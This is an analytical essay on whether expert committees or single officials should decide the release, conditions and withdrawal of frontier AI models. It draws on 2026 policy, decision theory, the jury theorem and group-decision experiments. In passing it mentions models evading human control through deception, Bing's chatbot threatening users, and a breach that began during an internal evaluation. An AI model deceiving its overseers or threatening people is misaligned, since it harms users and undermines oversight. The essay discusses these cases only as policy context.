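# Can regulatory committees make good decisions about frontier AI under time pressure and incomplete information?

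## What regulatory committees are and what they would decide about frontier AI

A regulatory committee is a group of people appointed to advise on or decide public rules, approvals or restrictions for a technology. Governments rely on such committees in fields such as nuclear power, medicine and finance. Several current proposals would create one for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its members would decide whether a developer may release a model, on what conditions, and when the developer must withdraw it. They would often have weeks or less to decide, and much of their evidence would come from the developer. People disagree about whether any committee can decide well under those conditions.

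The dispute became practical in 2026, when US officials began to review and restrict individual models. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, developers may give the government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers against two Anthropic models. By the end of June, OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the policy consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026) described a process that had apparently run until August without published criteria or defined timelines. The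 order's text creates no licensing requirement, but by October Adam Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was calling the administration's unpublished framework a "de facto" licensing system.

Legislators have moved more slowly. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that members of Congress had reached no clear consensus by early December on which ideas to enact. The leading ideas included federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation and mandatory incident reports. Some states already have binding laws. According to the lawyer Jonathan Tam, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons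 Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten resulting gaps, including the lack of any power to halt a deployment. Laws that fill such gaps need someone to apply them model by model, which could be an expert committee.

### What counts as frontier AI

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) gave an early full definition of frontier AI as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Developers train foundation models on broad data, and people can then adapt them to many tasks. Their examples of dangerous capabilities included enabling a non-expert to make a biological weapon and evading human control through deception. The definition excludes narrow systems, such as one that only searches for toxic molecules, because they thought more targeted rules suit those systems better.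 It includes models that *could* have dangerous capabilities because many precautions have to start before anyone knows whether a particular model does.

Anderljung and colleagues conceded that their wording was too imprecise for a statute, and drafters have since turned to quantities that are easier to check. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, sets two tests. The computing used to train the system must have cost more than $100 million, and an operator that offers the system to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Under Executive Order 14409, by contrast, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) designates "covered frontier models" based on classified tests of their cyber capabilities, so a developer cannot tell from public information alone whether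 a model qualifies.

Whichever test is used, the set of models that meet it keeps changing. In mid-November 2026, Zvi's newsletter *AI #195* listed Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra among the newest releases.

### Four kinds of body

People who call for an "AI regulator" may mean quite different institutions. These differ mainly in whether their conclusions are binding and how many people have to agree on them.

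An advisory panel gives an opinion that another official may accept or reject. For example, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology makes recommendations that the president is free not to follow. According to the conservative outlet RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force on AI, commissioned the council in October 2026 to examine risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Zoë Baird (2026) wants Congress to create a bipartisan commission and cites the one that followed the September 11 attacks. Despite its name, her commission would be an advisory panel, because it would work out options for the government to adopt.

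A multi-member commission makes binding decisions by a vote of its commissioners. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission works this way. In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) proposes an AI equivalent with a chair and, ideally, five members. It could investigate companies, make rules and impose civil penalties. Sunstein is undecided on whether it should also license models.

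A self-regulatory organisation is a private body, funded by an industry and supervised by government, that sets and enforces rules for that industry. The usual American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices Wall Street. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier AI modelled on FINRA. TechCentral reported in *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* that AI companies would fund the body and that independent technical experts would hold a majority on its board, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. Review would be voluntary at first. Once the review method was shown to work, a model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the US market, and the board's decisions would then carry much the same force as a commission's.

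The alternative to all three is a single administrator who heads an agency and decides alone, as at the Environmental Protection Agency, though staff may prepare the decision and other officials may comment on it. The NSA director's power to designate covered models fits this description, since the order requires the director to consult several colleagues but does not require their agreement. A cabinet department would normally fit it too. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to create one that would approve advanced models before deployment.

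Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) belongs to none of these types. Its staff test models and publish research, which supplies evidence to whoever makes the decisions, but the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that it "is not a regulator".

### The decisions and how long each allows

Setting the thresholds that determine which models fall under the rules, and which test results bring further duties or restrictions, is the slowest of the decisions and takes months. Executive Order 14409 gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process and fix the level at which a model counts as covered. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow 90 days for its first rules. The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days from 4 October to recommend how the government should oversee the technology, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. Part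 of the work is technical, such as choosing a test that distinguishes models that can run a serious cyberattack from those that cannot. Setting thresholds also requires a decision about how much risk the public should bear, which tests cannot settle and British law does not yet define.

In pre-release review, an outside body has weeks to examine a model before the public may use it. Reviewers run capability evaluations, which test what the model can do, including dangerous tasks, and then use the results to make a decision. Anderljung and colleagues describe options ranging from unrestricted deployment, through deployment with added safeguards, to no deployment. Hassabis proposed a window of up to 30 days, which The Indian Express, in *Demis Hassabis says AGI could arrive within years*, described as longer than most voluntary evaluations and shorter than many regulatory reviews. According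 to De Mooy, the government's limits on the launch of GPT-5.6 lasted two weeks. The pre-release decision may be the only one that matters for an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters for anyone to download, because nobody can reliably recall the copies.

When an incident occurs, regulators have only days or hours to decide whether to restrict a model, before the facts are in. An AI agent may have broken into an outside system, or users may have found a way round a released model's safeguards. The regulators' legal tool is an emergency order, a binding instruction issued at once, before the usual hearings and consultation. Sunstein would give his commission an explicit power to issue such orders. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, the bipartisan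 SAFE AI Act would include emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

The drafts differ widely in how quickly such an order could arrive. The AI Kill Switch Act would give companies up to 15 days to report an incident. The Homeland Security Department could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. A bill circulated by Anthropic would give outside evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department, according to the law firm Baker Botts in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The department could then ask a federal judge to halt the model, but only if the foreseeable harm exceeded $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or seriously injured. US officials have already acted faster than either draft provides for. In June, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic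 90 minutes to comply with its order, according to Mondaq's *License To Model*.

Some incidents fall outside this sequence. The breach of the AI platform Hugging Face that OpenAI disclosed in July began during an internal evaluation, with a model that OpenAI had not released. A committee whose authority started at pre-release review would have had no power over it. It seems the Homeland Security Department would also have had no power over it under the Kill Switch Act, which covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing.

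### The argument for committees

The argument for giving these decisions to a committee has three premises and a conclusion. Later sections test each premise, along with those of the opposing argument. Here, the premises are given as their supporters would put them.

1. Decisions about frontier AI turn on technical judgement that elected officials lack. Someone has to say whether a test result reveals a dangerous capability and whether a safeguard will hold, and Anderljung and colleagues stressed that such capabilities can arise unexpectedly and escape detection. Baird calls Congress unprepared. A new caucus in the House of Representatives intends to respond rapidly to AI incidents, and it will draw on its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence services to find out what went wrong, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report.

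2. Several experts judge better than one official. Sunstein argues that a body with several members is more deliberative and brings more perspectives to the highest level of the agency. The point has extra weight in a field where, as Hassabis wrote, "even the experts disagree". A lone appointee may hold only one of the competing views.

3. A standing body resists pressure from firms and politicians better than one person does. Anyone who wants a particular result from a commission must win over a majority of its members, who have colleagues watching them. Sunstein favours independence from the president for a similar reason, though he grants that there are counterarguments and doubts that the Supreme Court would allow it.

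4. Therefore a committee should hold the main power over the release, conditions and withdrawal of frontier models.

The conclusion follows from the three premises only if expertise and independence matter more in these decisions than speed and accountability to voters, which opponents deny.

### The argument against committees

1. Developers hold the evidence. They have the model, the internal test results and the records of what went wrong. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned, voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to new models before release nor disclosure of incidents. A committee of excellent judges who see only what a company chooses to show them may do no better than poor ones.

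2. Committees move more slowly than models change. OpenAI began its limited release of GPT-5.6 in late June and had reached GPT-6.2 by mid-November. A body that took half a year to settle a threshold would be applying it to models that did not exist when its members began work.

3. Committees depend on the industry for people and data. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, and some of them came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. Many took a pay cut to join. Under the Hassabis plan the money would come from the companies as well. Critics fear that such dependence leads to capture, the steering of regulation, repeatedly and by the industry's own effort, away from the public interest and towards the industry's.

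4. Advice without power is ignored, and power without accountability is illegitimate. An official under pressure can set a panel's opinion aside. A commission with binding powers avoids that problem, but its members would then settle how much danger the public must accept, and no voter chose them. The Commons committee held that decisions of this kind must ultimately rest with a government accountable to Parliament.

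5. Therefore a committee should not hold the main power over frontier models.

Someone who accepts this second conclusion can still want a committee in a smaller role. Its members might advise a minister, draft thresholds before a particular model is in dispute, or review an emergency order after an official has issued it. The disagreement is over who makes the final decision, and the answer could differ between a threshold that takes months to write and an order that takes effect in 90 minutes.

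## What makes a decision good when evidence is missing and waiting is costly

Whether a committee or a single official should have the final say depends partly on which would decide better. Results alone are a poor guide to that, because a careless decision can turn out better than a careful one. One committee might approve a model after a careful review, and the model might then cause a disaster that no available test could have predicted. Another might approve a dangerous model without reading the file and avoid a disaster only because nobody happens to misuse it.

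People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. In 1988 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked subjects to rate hypothetical decisions, such as a surgeon's choice to perform a risky operation with known odds of success. Subjects rated the same choice lower when told that the patient had died. Good outcomes can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before it broke apart in 1986, and *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) lists that record among the reasons engineers neglected safety warnings.

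Hindsight bias is a related error in which people see past events as more predictable than they were. Inquiries are prone to it because they start from a known disaster and work backwards. Investigators who search a large organisation's files for a warning may well find one, but it is much harder to establish how that warning looked at the time, among many others that came to nothing. Witnesses are of limited help because knowing the outcome can distort their memory of what they believed beforehand.

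### False approval and false restriction

A regulator can err either by allowing a model or product that should have been held back (a false approval) or by holding back one that should have been allowed (a false restriction). A needless delay is a false restriction for as long as it lasts. Writers on regulation disagree about which of these errors matches the statistical term "type I" and which matches "type II". Carpenter and Ting (2007), in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, call a false approval type I, while the columnist Walter Williams (2018) calls it type II.

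Most of the evidence on how regulators weigh these errors comes from medicines. Carpenter and Ting give an example of each from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 2004 Merck withdrew its arthritis drug Vioxx after a trial found double the rate of heart attacks and strokes among patients taking it, and an FDA epidemiologist attributed 27,000 to 55,000 deaths to the drug. The other example is a delayed approval. The physician William Wardell estimated that more than 10,000 Americans a year had died because one beta-blocker, a heart drug, arrived late. Carpenter and Ting caution that Wardell used no rigorous statistical method and that they know of no replication.

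The gap in evidence partly explains why regulators usually take more blame for false approvals than for false rejections. Patients can identify an approved drug that harmed them, but they may die without ever hearing of an unapproved drug that would have saved them. According to *Drug Kingpin* in Issues in Science and Technology, false approvals are visible and so expose regulators to attacks from the media and patient groups and to congressional investigations. In 1974 the FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, said he could find no case of a congressional committee investigating the agency for failing to approve a new drug.

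This pressure favours restriction when the people who lose by a refusal are scattered or unaware of their loss, and it weakens when they organise. Even *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction*, written by critics of the agency, grants that AIDS patients held officials accountable for withholding drugs. In Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), Carpenter describes investors, financial analysts and patient groups all pressing the agency as its deadlines approach. A frontier developer whose model officials have held back knows what it is losing each week and can afford lobbyists, so the pressure to restrict is probably weaker in AI than in medicine, at least until a disaster occurs.

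The FDA's single standard of proof has been too strict for some drugs and too lenient for others. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) calculated how much risk of approving an ineffective drug the agency should accept, given the burden of each disease. The conventional limit is 2.5%. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no effective treatment, they put the best limit at 27.9%. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, they found 2.5% too permissive.

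The structure of a review also affects which errors are more likely. Requiring a product to satisfy several reviewers in turn reduces false approvals but increases false restrictions. Allowing any one of several independent reviewers to approve it has the opposite effect. Carpenter and Ting draw both findings from earlier work on how agencies organise their decisions.

### Release now or review first

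An example with invented figures shows how a committee might weigh the two errors. A developer wants to release a model that has a severe flaw with probability p. The flaw would cause $20 billion in harm (H). A 30-day review would cost $0.5 billion (C) in delayed benefits and staff time. If the flaw exists, the review would find it with probability 0.8 (d), and the developer would then fix it at no further cost.

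The expected loss from releasing now is the probability of the flaw times the harm, or pH. The expected loss from reviewing first is the cost of the review plus the expected harm from a flaw that reviewers miss, or C + (1 − d)pH. At p = 5%, the expected loss is $1.0 billion from releasing now and $0.7 billion from reviewing first ($0.5 billion for the review plus a fifth of $1.0 billion), so the committee should review.

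The two options are equally good when pH = C + (1 − d)pH. Subtracting (1 − d)pH from both sides leaves dpH = C, so the break-even probability is

p* = C / (dH) = 0.5 / (0.8 × 20) ≈ 3.1%.

| Probability of a severe flaw | Expected loss, release now | Expected loss, review first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.20 billion | $0.54 billion | Release |
| 3.1% | $0.63 billion | $0.63 billion | Equal |
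| 5% | $1.00 billion | $0.70 billion | Review |
| 10% | $2.00 billion | $0.90 billion | Review |

Suppose the committee's experts give estimates of p from 1% to 10%. They could agree on the harm, the cost and the quality of the review and still disagree about what to do, even if none of them reasoned badly.

Reviewers also raise false alarms. If they wrongly flag a sound model with probability f, and each false alarm costs F = $2 billion in further delay, the break-even probability becomes (C + fF) / (dH + fF). At p = 5%, the committee should still review if f is 10%, which raises the break-even probability to 4.3%, but should release the model if f is 20%, which raises it to 5.5%.

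The $20 billion figure assumes that the developer can withdraw the model once harm appears. An open-weight model cannot be withdrawn, so suppose the harm reaches $60 billion. Ignoring false alarms, the break-even probability falls to about 1.0%, and nearly every expert whose estimate lies between 1% and 10% would now favour review. Waiting can also cause permanent harm, such as an attack during those 30 days that the new model would have helped defenders stop, but a committee that waits can still release the model next month.

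### When waiting is worth the cost

A review is valuable only if its result could change the decision. If a minister has promised a launch date and the committee will approve the model whatever the reviewers find, or if the committee has already decided to refuse, the review costs $0.5 billion and achieves nothing. In the invented example, at p = 5%, the review prevents an expected $0.8 billion of harm (dpH), which exceeds its cost. Even a perfect review would be worth no more than $1.0 billion, because that is the expected loss from release.

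The same reasoning shows when to stop reviewing. Suppose the review finds nothing and false alarms never occur. By Bayes' rule, an expert who began at 5% should now put the probability of a flaw at about 1.0%, and one who began at 10% should put it at about 2.2%. Both figures are below the break-even point of 3.1%, so although the experts still disagree about the risk, neither should want a second review of the same cost and quality.

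Some information about an AI system comes only from using it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a firm that can deploy a system now, pilot it or wait for a better one. Faster expected progress can make waiting more attractive, but what the firm learns from full deployment can outweigh that advantage. The comparison with regulators is loose because a committee's mistake harms the public, whereas a firm bears most of the harm from its own failed deployment. Still, the model suggests that a committee could sometimes learn more from a limited release than from another month of tests.

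The developer's behaviour also affects p. In Carpenter and Ting's model, a firm knows more than the regulator about its product and decides when to submit it. The regulator can deter firms from submitting the worst products but cannot screen out those just below its standard. The share of flawed AI models that reach a committee would therefore depend partly on how strict developers expect the committee to be.

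### When nobody can supply the probability

All these calculations need a value for p. Under deep uncertainty, experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on a model that would produce them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that this is true of forecasts of human extinction from AI. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and an astronomer can estimate that of an asteroid strike from physics and the record of smaller impacts. Forecasters of extinction from AI have no comparable record or theory, so their numbers are personal judgements.

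Those judgements vary widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's months-long tournament in late 2022, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the probability of human extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Specialist forecasters' median estimate was 0.38%, and few participants changed their minds. Track records would not show who was right. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, under one standard scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to reliably tell a perfect forecaster from one who never gives any event a probability below 1%.

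*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends stating probabilities because others can then check who predicts well. Such checks work better for frequent events than for extinction. Reviewers can count how often safeguards failed on earlier models, although the record is short and tests can miss capabilities. To use the break-even formula, experts need only say whether p is above or below about 3%. If they disagree about that, the committee needs another rule.

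The precautionary principle is the best-known rule for deciding when evidence is missing. In its strict form, regulators prohibit a risky activity until its proponents prove it safe. The Rio Declaration, a 1992 UN statement on the environment, has a milder version, which says that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against irreversible damage. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which argues that international law obliges states to regulate AI, says that under this version regulators would look for the cheapest effective protection without first having to show that its benefits exceed its costs. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, object that the strict form ignores the harm that regulation can do. Some defenders reply that even a small chance of an infinite loss, such as extinction, outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock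 answer that AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so the stakes are potentially infinite on both sides.

A committee could instead choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This rule appeals most when society could not recover from the worst outcome. It requires no probabilities, but it therefore ignores how unlikely the worst outcome is. In the invented example, the worst outcome is a loss of $20 billion under immediate release and $20.5 billion under review, because reviewers might miss the flaw. With only those two options, the committee would have to skip the review. If it could also refuse the model permanently, at a cost of $5 billion in lost benefits, it would have to refuse, even if the chance of a flaw were one in a million.

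Other writers recommend that officials choose options that do tolerably well across many scenarios. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) applies this rule to government preparations, favouring capabilities that are useful in many possible futures, along with cheap protection against the most severe ones. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, similarly favours policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the key assumptions behind them prove wrong. The rule suits investments such as technical staff and early-warning systems. It helps much less with a disputed model release, because there may be no option that does tolerably well in every scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that open models could make society more resilient if AI develops like earlier technologies, but could make a superintelligent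 system harder to control if it does not. Someone also has to choose which scenarios to consider, and leaving one out amounts to giving it a probability of zero.

### Evidence as a condition for acting

Casper and colleagues argue that demanding a high standard of proof can be a way to delay regulation. They describe earlier disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, in which industries promoted doubt about the science and then cited that doubt as a reason for inaction. They compare a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress, which opposed action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", with a similar passage in a 2024 letter by members of Congress against a Californian AI safety bill. Similar wording does not show similar motives, and they warn against treating everyone who asks for evidence as a single group.

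Their stronger point is that firms produce the evidence, and they have a reason not to if regulators cannot act without it. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers commonly advise firms not to put dangers in writing, because a court might later see the documents.

Casper and colleagues therefore separate substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how developers work, for example by requiring them to register models and report incidents. They accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules at once. By February 2025, Britain and the United States had each fully adopted only one of 15 evidence-gathering measures that Casper and colleagues recommend: a government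 AI institute.

Acting without evidence can also do harm. Kapoor and Narayanan point out in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that limits on releases restrict companies and ordinary users, most of whom have done nothing wrong. They recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software because it feared that criminals would use it. Courts and later administrations removed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce. The legal scholar John McGinnis would postpone regulation aimed at existential risk until regulators know more. Winter and Bullock also worry about premature rules, but they want regulators to prepare while they wait, because hiring experts and setting up secure testing take years.

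The two camps disagree less about process rules than this exchange suggests, since Narayanan and Kapoor also favour incident reporting and whistleblower protections. A compulsory 30-day review is harder to classify because it produces evidence, as a process rule does, but also keeps a product off the market. Its supporters therefore have to show that the findings could change the decision.

### Tests to apply before the outcome is known

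*From Sycophancy to Sensemaking* (2026), a paper on human decisions made with AI assistance, recommends judging a decision in advance by the premises and standards behind it, because outcomes are unreliable evidence of whether it was good. This suggests four tests for a regulatory committee. A committee could pass them all and still misjudge the risk, but one that fails them gives outsiders little reason to trust it, even when things turn out well.

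One test of a good decision is whether the members considered real alternatives. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists several options between full release and refusal, including gradual release and access for selected users. These options can change whether a review is worth its cost. If early access for vetted partners reduced the cost of the hypothetical review from $0.5 billion to $0.2 billion, the break-even probability would fall from 3.1% to about 1.3%, and some members who had opposed the review would support it.

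A committee making a good decision states its uncertainty by giving a range for the risk and naming the assumption that would reverse the decision if it were false. *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking* proposes that decision-makers mark each premise as draft, contested, committed or rejected, and take no consequential action until every essential premise is committed. The labels would work well in a committee's written reasons, but the ban on action could prevent it from acting in an emergency, when essential premises are often still in dispute.

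In a good decision process, the committee records dissent. If the majority put the risk at 2% and one member put it at 10%, the minutes should give both figures and the reasons for them. Investigators could then see what members believed before the outcome was known, which would give some protection against hindsight bias. The record would also protect the majority if they had answered the dissenter's argument with the best evidence available at the time.

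A decision made on incomplete evidence is better if the committee also sets a date to revise it. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends regulation that responds quickly as conditions change, and *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* recommends that officials revisit their choices whenever events pass signposts agreed beforehand. A committee could combine the two by letting a restriction lapse on a fixed day unless members renew it, and by reopening an approval if a specified kind of incident occurs. Once an open-weight model is released, a later review can change only the rules for future models, so members have to settle more of their doubts before they approve the release.

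## Whether groups judge better than individuals

Supporters of regulatory committees assume that several experts judge better than one official. Students in laboratory experiments have usually done better in groups than alone, and the mathematics also supports the assumption if the experts make their mistakes independently. But members of a committee judging a frontier model would share much of their evidence and argue with one another before voting, so their mistakes would probably not be independent.

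### The jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the best-known argument for collective judgement in 1785. His jury theorem applies to a group that votes on a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct. Each member has the same probability p of being right, independently of the others. If p is above one half, the majority of an odd-numbered group is more likely to be right than any single member. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty.

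Suppose a committee of five, the size Sunstein prefers for his AI commission, has to say whether a model has a dangerous flaw. Each member is right 60% of the time. The majority is right whenever three, four or five members are, which has a probability of

10(0.6³)(0.4²) + 5(0.6⁴)(0.4) + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 ≈ 0.68.

If five committee members are each right about a yes-or-no question 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 68% of the time. With eleven such members, it is right about 75% of the time. If each member is right less than half the time, a majority vote is less accurate than a single member. Five members who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only about 32% of the time. People can do worse than a coin toss when the evidence misleads them, for instance when a flawed model passes most of its tests.

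The theorem also assumes that members are equally competent. If one of the five is right 90% of the time and the other four 60%, a majority vote is right about 79% of the time. A government that could identify the best member would do better to let that person decide alone. The theorem also requires a question with a correct answer, so it does not apply to the question of how much risk the public should bear.

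### When experts share their errors

Independence is the assumption that real committees are least likely to meet. Suppose that half the time all five members follow the same source, such as the developer's safety report, and vote alike, while the rest of the time they judge independently. Each member is still right 60% of the time, but the majority is now right only 64% of the time. Enlarging the committee could never raise this above 80%, because half the time the whole committee would still be only as reliable as its one source.

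A similar limit applies when experts estimate a quantity and the committee averages their answers. If each expert's error has variance σ² and any two experts' errors have correlation r, the average of n estimates has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m independent estimates would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of opinions:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

| Number of experts | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
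|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 60 | 60 | 8.7 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

If the correlation between experts' errors is r = 0.3, sixty experts, the number on the EU's scientific panel on AI, are about as informative as three independent ones. Five experts are already as informative as more than two independent ones, so the other 55 add less than one. Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that all the experts share, so if they all underestimate how fast AI will advance, their average forecast will be too slow as well.

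AI experts may make the same mistakes because many learned the same methods, read the same papers and judge progress by the same benchmarks. They also rely on the same few developers for information about the newest models. Appointing people from different professions may help less than expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of experts who regularly forecast AI's development. The panel's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists showed no systematic differences in their forecasts.

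Individual panellists do disagree with one another. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attribute roughly half of the variation in the forecasts to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. Neither finding gives a value for r, which would require comparing many forecasts with outcomes. Still, they suggest that a committee would gain more from members who hold different views about AI than from members with different job titles.

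### Experiments on committees and individuals

*Are Two Heads Better Than One?* (Blinder and Morgan, 2000) tested whether groups decide better than individuals by having the same people make decisions alone and in groups of five. Alan Blinder had been vice-chairman of the US Federal Reserve Board, where committees had struck him as slow to change course.

Blinder and Morgan had 100 students, mostly Princeton undergraduates, draw coloured balls from an electronic urn. The urn started half red and half blue, then switched to 70% one colour at a random point in the first ten draws. Players had to say which colour had become more common. They earned 60 points for a correct answer and lost one point for each draw between the switch and their answer. Groups named the right colour 89.3% of the time, against 84.3% for individuals, and their overall scores were 3.7% higher. The score advantage fell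 to 2.3% when Blinder and Morgan excluded early rounds in which players were still learning.

By the jury theorem, the majority of five independent players who were each right 84.3% of the time would be right about 97% of the time. The groups probably did worse because all five members watched the same draws, so an unlucky run could mislead everyone.

In the other experiment, students who had taken a macroeconomics course set interest rates for a simulated economy over 20 quarters. They tried to hold unemployment near 5% and inflation near 2%, and had to notice a lasting change in the economy amid random fluctuations. Groups scored 3.5% higher than individuals. Their first move was in the wrong direction 9.5% of the time, compared with 15.7% for individuals.

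Groups were no slower in either experiment, but Blinder and Morgan measured speed by how much data players wanted before acting. In the urn game, groups waited for 6.6 draws after the switch and individuals for 6.4, a difference small enough to be chance. Blinder and Morgan kept no systematic record of clock time but were "quite certain" that groups took longer. Longer meetings are a much bigger problem for a regulator who has to respond to an incident within hours than for a central bank that sets interest rates every few weeks.

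Groups were also almost equally accurate whether they decided by majority or had to be unanimous, and in the urn game the unanimity rule led to slightly earlier decisions. Once three or four students agreed, the others nearly always joined them at once. But students playing for about $15 had little reason to hold out. A regulator who thinks that colleagues are about to approve a dangerous model has a much better reason, so a unanimity rule could cause delays that these experiments would not reveal.

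Blinder and Morgan (2008), in *Leadership in Groups*, repeated the interest-rate game with 252 students at Berkeley. Groups again did better, averaging 86.6 points against 81.1 for individuals. Groups of eight beat groups of four by only 1.3 points after adjustment for members' ability. Correlated errors could explain the small gain, though Blinder and Morgan also suggest that the best size may lie between four and eight. In half the sessions, they made the highest-scoring individual the group's leader, who announced its decisions, broke ties and earned double. Groups with leaders did no better than groups without them.

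The gain was larger in an experiment at the Bank of England. Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot (2005), in *Committees Versus Individuals*, tested 170 students from the London School of Economics in 34 committees of five. Committees averaged 68 points, while individuals averaged 41, or 51 in the final rounds, after more practice. Part of the gain arose because a computer applied the median of the five votes, so one or two bad votes could not do damage. Lombardelli and colleagues attribute the rest to members learning from one another's choices.

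That learning did not seem to come from discussion. Committees averaged 67 points when members could talk and 69 when they could only see one another's votes. Lombardelli and colleagues expect discussion to be more useful in real policymaking, and report that earlier trials with Bank staff gave a different result.

Judged by the final individual rounds, the committees outperformed four of their five members but not the best one. This favours a committee if nobody can tell beforehand who the best judge will be, which Lombardelli and colleagues think may often be the case. The argument for a committee is weaker when the alternative is an administrator with a long public record of good decisions.

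Regulators of frontier AI would have a harder task than these students. The students learned their scores after every round, whereas a committee may never find out whether a model it refused was dangerous. The students all saw the same accurate data, unlike the nuclear regulators who worked from fragmentary reports during the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. They also had a single goal, set by the experimenters as a formula, and no company lobbied them. Blinder and Morgan caution that their groups never disagreed about objectives and never faced a crisis.

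The experiments also compared groups with people who worked entirely alone, whereas the head of an agency can consult staff and outside experts before deciding. A fairer test would compare a committee with one official who had heard the same five opinions, but none of these experiments did that.

### How discussion can mislead a group

A committee should benefit from combining facts that its members hold separately, but in 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus found that groups often fail to combine them. They asked groups of four students to choose among three fictional candidates for student president. When every member read all the facts, most groups picked the strongest candidate. When Stasser and Titus divided the facts so that each member saw only some of that candidate's merits, fewer than a quarter of the groups did.

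Psychologists call a decision a hidden profile when the evidence is split among a group's members and the best option is apparent only to someone who has all of it. Chance alone makes a fact that only one member knows less likely to come up. If each of five members has a 40% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to one member comes up 40% of the time, while a fact known to all five comes up 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵). In 2012 Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy Lauretta McLeod combined the results of 65 studies and found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the right answer than groups whose members all had full information.

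An AI committee would be prone to overlooking information that only one member has, because governments would appoint specialists to it. A biologist and a security engineer might each know of a warning sign that seems minor by itself. Unless both mention what they know, the committee will spend its meeting on the developer's summary, which everyone has read.

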